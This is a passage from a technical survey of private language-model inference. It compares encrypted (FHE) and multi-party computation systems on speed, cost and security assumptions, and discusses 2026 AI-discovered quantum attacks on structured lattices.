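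AR-HE seems very slow here, since its model has about one sixty-fifth as many parameters as Llama-3-8B. Running the full loop on the host explains little of the difference. Kanpak and Unat calculated that the host would save only 2.2 per cent of its time if the user's device decrypted the scores, chose each token and sent it back encrypted.

Bootstrapping explains much more. On an H100, one bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds in AR-HE and 18.8 milliseconds in TurboFHE. This ratio of about 20 is only a rough guide, because the two groups use different software libraries and encryption settings, and You and colleagues timed the bootstrap by itself rather than inside a running model. Still, AR-HE's 1,072 bootstraps account for about 395 of its 544 seconds. Kanpak and Unat also estimate that their system would need 4,260 bootstraps, or 1,569 seconds, to generate a new Llama-3-8B token. At TurboFHE's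 speed, the same number of bootstraps would take 80 seconds, roughly comparable to Cachemir's 97.

The 4,630 seconds for reading the prompt also makes the task look harder than it is. In separate runs, the skipping and packing methods cut the time for a 32-token prompt by about 80 per cent, though saving keys and values doesn't help with this stage.

Other differences affect the table too. AR-HE ran with random weights, which doesn't change the timing but means the tests don't measure the quality of its writing. Yu and colleagues estimated the 97 seconds per token by timing the parts of one layer separately and adding them up for all 32 layers. TurboFHE's result depends heavily on which encrypted program it ran. For the figures in the table, You and colleagues rebuilt Sylph, another group's method whose code is not public. When they ran Cerium's program instead, one layer took 10.6 seconds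 on a single H100, exactly as in Cerium. The drop from 370 to 94.5 seconds therefore comes almost entirely from Sylph's mathematics. TurboFHE's own planning matters when several GPUs share the work.

Kanpak and Unat reject letting the user's device choose each token, because the device would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens. That seems a weak objection for many uses, since the device can run unattended, choose the highest score exactly, and stop when the answer ends. The more serious problem is that their security proof would no longer apply, because it assumes that nothing the user sends to the host depends on a decrypted result.

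### Chips built for encrypted computation

Intel demonstrated Heracles, a processor designed for FHE, at a chip conference in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor, depending on the operation. According to daily.dev, a voter's encrypted query about a ballot took 14 microseconds in the live demonstration instead of 15 milliseconds.

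A ballot lookup takes far less computation than running a language model, and a server processor is a weak baseline. Yu and colleagues' program ran 158 times as fast on a GPU as on a server processor with 192 threads. If Heracles had the same kind of advantage over a server processor on a language model, which nobody has shown, it might be ten or thirty times as fast as a GPU.

Other companies make smaller claims. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Niobium's claim that its FHE processor, then in private testing, runs twice as fast as any GPU or specialised accelerator. The processor uses a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

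Many of the fastest designs exist only in simulation. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200 GPUs with three simulated designs, the best of which was 4.4 times as fast as Cerium. Physical chips exist for TFHE, a scheme that handles a few bits at a time. *YATA* reports a measured time of 0.32 milliseconds for the main step of a TFHE bootstrap on a chip of 5.93 square millimetres, while simulated designs ranged from 0.03 to 0.60 milliseconds on 37 to 198 square millimetres. None of these results includes a language model, so for now the only measurements for language models come from GPUs.

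### What one encrypted prompt costs

Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide from the GPU marketplace Akash, gives prices from about $2 to $12 an hour and a market median near $3.39. At the median price, TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds cost

94.5 / 3,600 × $3.39 = $0.089,

or about 9 cents for a prompt of 100 words. Jayashankar and colleagues measured the same task without encryption at 0.03 seconds on one H100, which costs about 0.003 cents. Encryption therefore multiplies the cost by about 3,000. The true factor for a busy service is probably higher, because an ordinary GPU can process many unencrypted prompts at once.

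Getting the result faster costs more. Eight H100s finish in 25.3 seconds, but the user pays for all eight, so the prompt takes 202 GPU-seconds and costs 19 cents. A cheaper processor can be the better choice. TurboFHE took 85.3 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, which Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists at $3 an hour, so the prompt costs 7 cents. H100 rents had risen by 35 per cent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, but a change in rent affects the encrypted and the unencrypted prompt equally.

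Nine cents covers only reading the prompt, but that is nearly the full cost of a task with a one-word answer, such as deciding whether a short radiology report mentions a fracture. A hospital with 1,000 such reports a day would pay about $89 daily instead of 3 cents, and two H100s could keep up with the work. Some hospitals would find that a reasonable price for not showing the reports to anyone.

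Generating text is much more expensive. At Cachemir's speed, a 100-token answer would take 2.7 hours and cost about $9, assuming an A100 costs as much to rent as an H100. With AR-HE, 100 tokens from GPT-2 small would take more than 16 hours and cost about $55, even if later tokens took no longer than early ones. Llama-3-8B and GPT-2 small are also far less capable than the closed models a hospital would consider paying for.

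### Whose secrets the encryption keeps

In all five systems, the weights are unencrypted on the host's machine. The encryption hides the prompt, the answer and all intermediate results from the host. The host still learns the prompt's length, the number of tokens requested and which model ran.

Users also have to keep decrypted answers from the host. CKKS is approximate, so each decrypted result carries a tiny error that depends on the secret key, and a host that sees enough exact results may be able to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat's proof therefore covers only users who never reveal a decrypted result to the host, which excludes anyone who publishes the generated text or even resends a request because the first answer looked wrong. Adding noise to each result is a known remedy, but Kanpak and Unat have not worked out how much their system would need.

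This arrangement suits a hospital that sends records to a model on the vendor's servers, but it doesn't protect the owner's weights when the model runs on the hospital's servers. For that, the owner would also have to encrypt the weights, as in the FHE version of OML.

Encrypting the weights would make the most common operation take much more computation. Nearly all the multiplications in a language model combine a weight with a number derived from the prompt. The host can multiply a ciphertext by a list of known numbers if the weights are unencrypted, but otherwise it has to multiply two ciphertexts, which requires an additional step with one of the extra keys.

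Fan and colleagues' timings give a rough estimate of how much slower inference would be with encrypted weights. Even when the weights are known, attention requires multiplying two ciphertexts, because both inputs come from the encrypted prompt. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, this took 0.8 seconds for about 134 million individual multiplications, while the roughly 28 billion multiplications by known weights took 5.3 seconds. On average, a multiplication took about 30 times as long when both inputs were encrypted. If the same ratio held for encrypted weights, a layer would take nearly three minutes instead of 11 seconds. This estimate is probably too high, because large weight matrices can be processed more efficiently than the small matrices in attention.

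Encrypting the weights would also increase memory use, because Cerium's compression relies on repeating patterns that encryption destroys. In Cerium's layout, encrypted weights would need at least the original 112 TB. The owner would also have to keep the key and, as in OML, could then read whatever it decrypted for the hospital.

### Proving that the host ran the right model

All the encrypted systems above assume a semi-honest host. A malicious host could run a cheaper model or attack the user's key with malformed ciphertexts, much as a user could attack the owner's key in OML.

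A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret parts. The host first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one particular set of weights without disclosing them. With each answer it sends a proof that those weights, applied to that prompt, produced that answer. The user can check the proof much faster than the host can make it. (The proof doesn't show that the committed weights are the model in the advertisement, so someone trustworthy has to establish that separately.)

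These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) compares newer systems by the time they need per parameter per token. FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret, takes 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on an H100 with 24 processor cores, counting only the parameters the model uses for a given token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds on an older GPU.

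For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 128-token prompt, FlashProve's rate would give

0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 8 × 10⁹ × 128 = 0.57 seconds,

which costs about 0.05 cents at the same rent. This is an extrapolation, because FlashProve's test used a much larger model and a longer text. But it suggests that proving a computation takes around 20 times as long as doing it, whereas encrypting the prompt takes about 3,000 times as long.

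Spot checks take even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the host commits to every intermediate number, then reveals only the numbers and weights along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the user's check takes 12.4. However, the user downloads about 3.4 MB and sees some of the weights, and checking one path can miss a change elsewhere.

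A user cannot yet hide a prompt from the host and also get proof that the host ran the language model correctly. FlashProve and zkLLM prove computations on unencrypted data, so the host sees the prompt. A proof of computation on ciphertexts must also cover every rotation and bootstrap, and Cascudo and colleagues' method for such proofs has only scaled to networks with 30 inputs.

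## The lattice results of November 2026 and what encryption itself assumes

Encrypted prompts in those systems stay secret only as long as Ring-LWE is too hard to solve. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of this problem much faster than cryptographers had expected, though only at sizes far beyond those in use. The algorithm uses the same algebraic structure that makes FHE fast enough to run a language model.

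### Equations with small errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations whose results are slightly wrong. The cryptographer Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, writes it as

y = A · s + e (mod q).

Here A is a public table of random numbers, s is a secret list of n numbers, and e is a list of small random errors. "Mod q" means the arithmetic wraps around at q. An attacker who sees A and y has to find s.

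Take q = 100, so that only the last two digits of any result count, and let the secret be (7, 4).

| Equation | Exact result | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23·s₁ + 61·s₂ | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| 58·s₁ + 15·s₂ | 66 | −1 | 65 |
| 94·s₁ + 37·s₂ | 6 | +1 | 7 |

With the exact results, anyone could use school algebra to find the secret from the first two equations. The same algebra on the published results gives (75, 21), which is far from the secret (7, 4). It also fails the third equation, because the last two digits of 94·75 + 37·21 are 27, which is not close to 7.

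An attacker who knows that no error is larger than 1 can still try all nine pairs of errors in the first two equations and test each answer on the third. Only (7, 4) passes. With 512 unknowns, this approach would take 3⁵¹² attempts, or about 10²⁴⁴.

To encrypt a bit, the sender adds 50 to a published result for a 1 and nothing for a 0. For a 1, the first equation's result goes from 6 to 56. Someone who knows the secret can work out the exact result, 5, and subtract it from 56 to get 51, which is close to 50, so the bit is 1. To someone without the secret, 56 looks like any other number below 100 and doesn't reveal the bit.

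LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding s amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given point. Oded Regev proved that any efficient method for solving LWE would also solve the hardest cases of certain older lattice problems. The website Stealth Cloud lists this proof among the main reasons for confidence in LWE.

The proof supports FHE less than it seems to. Smart points out that Regev's original result applies only if a standard measure of the errors' size exceeds 2√n, which is 512 for n = 65,536. In BGV, an FHE scheme closely related to CKKS, this measure is typically about 5. People therefore trust such schemes mostly because attacks have failed. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Engelberts, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest known attacks on lattices in general still take time that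 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### A table built from one row

Plain LWE is slow because A contains at least n² numbers. Ring-LWE needs only one random row and derives the others from it. With n = 4 and the row (5, 2, 8, 3), the table is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| −3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| −8 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| −2 | −8 | −3 | 5 |

Each row is the one above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. Multiplying by this table is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule x⁴ = −1. Mathematicians call the general version, in which n is any power of two, a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n.

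The savings are large at the sizes FHE needs. Smart gives typical BGV values of n up to about 65,536 and q around 2¹⁰²⁴. At the largest n, a full table would fill 550 GB, while one row fills 8.4 MB. Fast methods for multiplying polynomials also cut the work from about n² steps to about n log n, roughly 4,000 times fewer at this size. The same algebra gives CKKS its thousands of slots. BFV, which computes on whole numbers, also depends on this algebra.

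Module-LWE is a compromise that builds A from a small grid of these structured blocks. The number of blocks in each row is the rank, k, and Ring-LWE is the case k = 1. The American standards agency NIST chose Module-LWE for ML-KEM, which is used to agree on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. Both are among NIST's "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

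The extra structure might help attackers too, but for years nobody found a good way to use it. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quotes the designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks made no use of the structure. Others were uneasy, including the quantum computing theorist Aaronson. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and never getting a fully convincing answer.

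### What Anthropic's models found

Anthropic released four papers on results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper contains the attack, which works on low-rank structured lattices built from power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published versions of the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

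A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its verdict the same day. It has 21 members, from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), and several of them had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

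n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank.

This running time grows much more slowly with n than an exponential one. If we leave out poly(k) and take logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) rises from 2⁶⁴ at n = 256 to 2²⁵⁶ at n = 65,536, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Running times like n^(log n) are called "quasi-polynomial", and cryptographers don't normally regard a problem with such an attack as hard.

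The formula is a poor guide to the security of real keys because it leaves out huge constants. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has n = 256 and k = 2. CIRG used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost, and found that it would still need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512. Designers usually consider a scheme secure if the best attack takes more than 2¹²⁸ operations. (Some news reports lost the superscript and printed "21000", which NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives as a number of quantum bits.) At this size, the older attacks, which ignore the structure, are much faster but still far from practical.

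The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the models searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort each attempt took.

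Reactions ranged widely. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) took its headline from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company. Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the damage depends strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. Anthropic itself called the result "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices.

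Mumtaz is right about today's keys, but a security assumption also has to hold against attacks nobody has found yet, and CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon. It is unclear whether they will make real systems easier to break. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, one of the inventors of Ring-LWE and a member of the group, thinks researchers may improve the attack but that it remains very far from practical, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

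For now, CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older methods. It advises users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) tells companies that already use the standards to do nothing yet, because a mistake made in a rushed change is the greater risk.

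### Why FHE is more exposed than ordinary encryption

CIRG estimated the attack's cost for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, not for FHE schemes, but the formula allows a rough comparison. CKKS normally uses Ring-LWE, so its rank is 1, the value at which poly(k) protects it least. But its n is much larger. At n = 65,536, the formula gives 2²⁵⁶ operations even if every hidden constant is 1. An improved attack would also have to halve that exponent to reach 2¹²⁸.

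If such an attack appeared, FHE would be harder to repair. Designers can usually answer a better attack by doubling n, which roughly doubles the exponent in the attack's running time. If the attack took n^(log n) time, doubling n from 65,536 to 131,072 would raise the base-2 exponent only from 256 to 289, or 13 per cent. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get stronger by raising the rank, and the new attack works poorly at higher rank. An FHE scheme could in principle do the same, but it would lose some speed.

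Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports his view that the efficient FHE schemes, such as BFV and CKKS, belong to the affected family, while GSW, an older scheme that can run on plain LWE, does not. But GSW is very inefficient.

A rough calculation shows how inefficient plain LWE is. In GSW, the ciphertext of a single bit is a matrix. With n = 1,000 and q = 2³², it has about 1,000 rows and 32,000 columns and takes up 128 MB. A CKKS ciphertext with the large n and q above takes up about 17 MB and holds 32,768 numbers. Multiplying two encrypted bits in GSW requires multiplying two of these matrices, which takes around a trillion simple steps. Reading a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B involves about a trillion multiplications of ordinary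 numbers, each of which takes at least a hundred bit operations. A GPU that managed 10¹⁵ steps a second would need more than 3,000 years to read the prompt, compared with 94.5 seconds for the fastest CKKS system. Cleverer uses of plain LWE would be much faster than this, but they would have to be about a billion times faster to match CKKS.

TFHE does not easily avoid these assumptions either. It encrypts data under plain LWE, but its usual bootstrapping keys rely on ring LWE and contain the encrypted secret key.

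For ordinary encryption, moving to plain LWE mainly means larger keys. Two schemes are also easy to combine: two parties can agree on one key with ML-KEM and another with an unrelated method, then mix the keys so that an attacker has to break both schemes. This doesn't work for a host that computes on ciphertexts, because both schemes would have to support the whole computation, and nearly all practical FHE relies on some form of LWE. Buterin therefore wants researchers to develop other foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup".

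Structured lattices have also become slightly weaker against ordinary computers. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. In a footnote, CIRG mentions recent attacks that use this refutation to solve structured lattice problems in slightly less than exponential time, without a quantum computer. CIRG keeps these attacks separate from Anthropic's result and bases none of its recommendations on them. The attacks are a reason not to treat the absence of large quantum computers as a complete defence.

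### Two false alarms and a real break

Researchers had twice before announced quantum attacks on plain LWE, which would have left FHE with no fallback. On 10 April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* described a polynomial-time algorithm for LWE when q is large enough compared with the errors.

Smart checked whether real schemes met the attack's stated conditions. Kyber and TFHE did not, but BGV seemed to meet them by a wide margin because its q is very large. On a closer reading, Smart found that the attack needed far more equations than any real scheme publishes. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the algorithm's ninth step that Chen could not fix, and the matter ended on 19 April.

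On 3 August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, after whom one of the earliest quantum algorithms is named, submitted *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). The paper claimed a fast solution to this problem and relied on the problem's known links to LWE. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, noted that FHE schemes based on LWE would be affected as well. Other researchers had published a refutation by 15 August.

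Both false alarms ended within two weeks because of a mistake in the argument. The November result is very unlikely to fail the same way because its proofs have been checked by computer.

AI had also found a weakness in a lattice scheme before the November result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the research, according to The Hacker News (2026), while people set the direction, provided the computing power and checked the results. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice and weakens the scheme significantly. It affected no system in use, but HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal (*From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES*, 2026).

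These cases change how much confidence a long record of failed attacks justifies. If an AI model can find weaknesses that specialists missed for years, twenty years without a successful attack is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. But a scheme that survives a serious search by the best models has passed a harder test than any before. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that only such attempts would make people trust cryptography more.

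In a joint statement in early December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the other cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the details. They describe the weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers and as no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that American security agencies gave a similar assessment on 2 December.

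### A broken scheme exposes the past

Someone can store encrypted data they can't read today and decrypt it once they have the means. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, a strategy that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later".

FHE makes such collection easy. A hospital that sends encrypted records to a host also sends bootstrapping keys, and the host can save both. If someone finds a practical attack on Ring-LWE in 2040, the host could recover the hospital's secret key and read every record encrypted with it since 2026. Switching to a better scheme in 2035 would protect only the records sent after the switch. In the FHE version of OML, the owner publishes the encrypted weights, so anyone can collect them without intercepting anything.

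A flaw in a TEE exposes any data on the chip while an attacker can exploit the flaw. Once the flaw is known, the hospital can stop sending records to that type of chip. Records that the chip processed and erased before anyone attacked it stay safe. But the danger comes sooner than a break in the encryption, because the attacker needs a flaw in one product rather than a breakthrough in mathematics.

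How much the delayed risk matters depends on how long the secret has to last. Suppose the chance that someone breaks a scheme is 0.1 per cent in any given year. Over N years, the chance of at least one break is

1 − 0.999^N.

Weights that a better model will make obsolete in three years face a risk of 0.3 per cent over that time. The medical record of a 30-year-old should stay private for perhaps 50 years, which raises the risk to 4.9 per cent. A hospital that compares FHE with a TEE has to count the risk over this whole period for every record it sends.

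TEEs are also partly exposed to this problem, because records travel to the chip encrypted and an eavesdropper can store that traffic too. Attestations also depend on digital signatures, which an attacker could forge after breaking the signature scheme. But a TEE decrypts the data before computing on it, so it works with any kind of encryption. Its users can follow CIRG's advice and combine two unrelated schemes with little overhead, whereas an FHE user must rely on the lattice problem alone.

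## Splitting a model's computation among parties who must not collude

FHE's security depends on lattice problems being hard, but secure multi-party computation (MPC) can do without that assumption. MPC usually starts from secret sharing, in which the user splits each number into random pieces, called shares, and sends them to different servers. The servers compute on the shares and return shares of the answer. A single share reveals nothing about the number, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, but if enough servers pool their shares, they can reconstruct the user's inputs and the answer.

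### Computing on shares

Suppose a user wants to split the secret input 7 between two servers, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits. The user picks a random number, 82, for server A and gives server B 25, because 82 + 25 = 107, which ends in 07. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. This is the one-time pad again, with one share as the key and the other as the ciphertext.

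Working modulo 100, suppose a second secret, 6, has the shares 61 and 45. To add the secrets, each server adds its own two shares, without exchanging any messages. The results are 43 and 70, which add up to 13. Multiplying a secret by a number that both servers know also requires no messages. Tripling the shares of 7 gives 46 and 75, which add up to 21.

Multiplying two secrets takes a round of messages, because the product mixes A's shares with B's. The usual method, which Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple prepared in advance: two random numbers a and b and their product c, all in shares. The servers publish x − a and y − b, which reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Then

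xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b).

The two differences are now public, so each server can compute its share of the result alone. (Only server A adds the last term.)

| | Server A | Server B | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 82 | 25 | 7 |
| y | 61 | 45 | 6 |
| a | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| b | 90 | 27 | 17 |
| c = ab | 73 | 37 | 10 |
| x − a, published | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| y − b, published | 71 | 18 | 89 |
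| xy | 24 | 18 | 42 |

The servers need a fresh triple each time, because using the same a for two secrets would reveal the difference between them, just as reusing a one-time pad does. The two servers can prepare the triples together with slower cryptography, or a third party, the dealer, can supply them. If the dealer told server B the value of a, B could recover x, so the dealer must not collude either.

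### Why softmax and activation functions cost so much

Most of a language model's multiplications are in its linear layers, which multiply the input by a matrix of weights. The servers can do this without exchanging anything if the weights are public. If the weights are secret, the servers can use one triple of random matrices for the whole matrix multiplication instead of a separate triple for every product. With a 128-token prompt and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, they publish about 524,000 masked inputs to perform 2.1 billion multiplications. They also publish 17 million masked weights, but only once, because the weights don't change between prompts.

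Comparisons are harder. ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, and a single share reveals nothing about the sign. If 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1, the shares 82 and 25 add up to 7 modulo 100, while 82 and 5 add up to 87, which stands for −13. To find the sign without revealing the number, the servers have to work out the carries of a secret addition bit by bit, which normally takes several rounds of communication.

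Other functions need both comparisons and multiplications. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, compute the activation function GeLU as 0 below −4, as x above 3, and with two polynomials in between. The servers must not learn which piece applies, so they compute all of them and multiply each by a secret 0 or 1. For softmax, they find the largest score, subtract it from the others, and approximate the exponential of the results by

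(1 + x/32)³²,

which takes five squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. They replace the exponential of anything below −14 with 0. CKKS has no such easy cut-off.

In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) measured the traffic in SIGMA, an earlier system that uses two servers, each with a GPU. When SIGMA ran BERT-base on 128 tokens, softmax, GeLU and normalisation accounted for 54 per cent of the traffic during the computation and a much larger share of the material prepared in advance.

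SIGMA uses function secret sharing to reduce the number of communication rounds. For each number x that needs a comparison, a dealer picks a random mask r and prepares two keys, one for each server. The servers publish x + r, and each applies its key to it to get a share of the answer. This takes only one exchange, but the keys are large and work only once. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) puts a comparison key at more than a kilobyte, whereas a 64-bit masked number takes 8 bytes. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.1 GB of prepared material for one run of BERT-base, more than 90 per cent of it keys of this kind.

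### Who holds the shares

PUMA splits every number, including the weights, into three pieces that add up to it, and gives each of three servers a different pair. The product of two numbers is then the sum of nine products of pieces, and for each of these, at least one server holds both pieces. The servers compute their parts, add random masks and each pass one number to a neighbour, so they need no triples. Any two servers together hold all three pieces, so the protection fails if two collude. The model owner and the user can each run one server.

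SIGMA and its successor FuseFSS use two servers and a dealer, no two of which may collude. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, which suits a user with private prompts and an open model. The method also works with secret weights, but their headline times do not include the overhead of keeping the weights secret.

A protocol can run between the owner and the user alone. Collusion is then no threat, because each would be giving away its own secret. In *FESC* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), the user holds a CKKS key and the owner keeps the weights. The owner computes the linear steps on encrypted numbers and subtracts a random number before each nonlinear step. In the simplified arithmetic above, if the encrypted value is 7 and the random number is 25, the user decrypts 82, and the two parties now hold shares of 7. They carry out the nonlinear step on the shares and then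 return to fresh ciphertexts, which avoids bootstrapping. However, the system relies on the same lattice problem as FHE, and the user's machine has to take part throughout. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that all these methods require the provider to run the protocol too, so a hospital cannot adopt one on its own.

### What the systems cost

PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter language model under MPC. The "five minutes" in its paper's title refers to the time LLaMA-7B takes to generate one token. The measured times were somewhat shorter, at 200 seconds for the first token after an eight-token prompt and 164 seconds for the next. The output matched that of the unprotected model.

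*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) collects results from 62 systems, including SIGMA and the 2025 two-party system BumbleBee.

| Source | System | Model and task | Parties | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | PUMA | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens in, 1 out | 3 servers | 200 s | 1.8 GB exchanged |
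| Das and colleagues | BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B, 1 token out | Owner and user | 832 s | 5.6 GB exchanged |
| Das and colleagues | SIGMA | 13 billion parameters, one pass | 2 servers, dealer | 38 s | 19 GB exchanged, 419 GB of keys |
| Ma and colleagues | FuseFSS | LLaMA-7B, reading 64 tokens | 2 servers, dealer | 8.9 s | 134 GB of keys |
| Ma and colleagues | FuseFSS | Llama-3.1-8B, reading 64 tokens | 2 servers, dealer | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys |
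| Ma and colleagues | FuseFSS | BERT-base, reading 128 tokens | 2 servers, dealer | 1.1 s | 0.9 GB exchanged per server, 13.7 GB of keys |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues found one whose papers reported results under matching conditions. Still, BumbleBee's time is about five times PUMA's for a later token of the same model, which gives some idea of how much slower the computation is without a third party.

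FuseFSS's 8.9 seconds do not include delivering the 134 GB of keys, which takes almost two minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The keys do not depend on the prompt, so the dealer can send them overnight. But a hospital with 1,000 such prompts a day would use up 134 TB of keys daily, enough to fill a 12-gigabit-a-second line all day. The fastest FHE system takes 94.5 seconds on one GPU to process a prompt twice as long, and it can use the same keys for every prompt.

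Distance between the servers also slows the computation. PUMA's servers had a 20-gigabit connection and a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues project that FuseFSS's time for BERT-base would rise from 1.1 seconds to 3.4 seconds at 8 gigabits a second with a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, and to 9.9 seconds at 3.2 gigabits a second with a round trip of 4 milliseconds. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of messages. Between distant cities, with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the rounds alone would add 55 seconds. Splitting the computation among independent organisations in different places is therefore slower than the laboratory times suggest.

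Processing long texts is possible but slow. With a small 12-layer model, FESC takes 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens on one A100, or 36 minutes on four. Zhu and colleagues chose a Mamba-2-type model, which has no attention, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

SIGMA's 13-billion-parameter model, from 2024, is still the largest in Das and colleagues' collection that uses all its parameters for every token and has run under full cryptographic protection. CryptoMoE, a 2025 system, ran a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for any one token. A system with 70 billion parameters encrypts only part of the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project 115 seconds per token and 1.4 TB of keys with SIGMA's method, 27 minutes per token with PUMA's, and 2.3 hours per token with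 BumbleBee's. These are extrapolations, but all three methods would be unsuitable for conversation even if the projections were off by a factor of two or three.

### Servers that cheat

PUMA, SIGMA, BumbleBee, FuseFSS and FESC all assume semi-honest parties, as do 55 of the 62 systems in the collection. Only four protect against malicious ones. Without such protection, a server can change an answer unnoticed. If server B in the example returned 19 instead of 18, the user would get 43 instead of 42.

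A common defence attaches a check to every secret x by having the servers also hold shares of k·x, where k is a number none of them knows. A server that shifts x by 1 must shift k·x by k to escape detection, so it has to guess k. Xue and colleagues compute with numbers up to about 2⁶¹, so a single guess has about a one in 2 × 10¹⁸ chance of being right. They use three such checks at once.

They estimate that protection against cheating raises the prepared material for one BERT-base run from 17.1 to 37.6 GB. The time on a local network rises from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds, of which 37.6 seconds are spent delivering the material. Their design generates the material inside a protected module in each server, which would cut the total time to 3.8 seconds. But the modules have access to the secret values, so the user must trust the hardware again.

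*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller penalty. Its three-server protocol withstands malicious behaviour, and its online speed on BERT and GPT-2 is comparable to that of several semi-honest systems. But some of those systems have only two parties, which makes them slower to begin with. The estimate by Xue and colleagues, a little more than double, is the better guide to the added overhead because it compares similar protocols.

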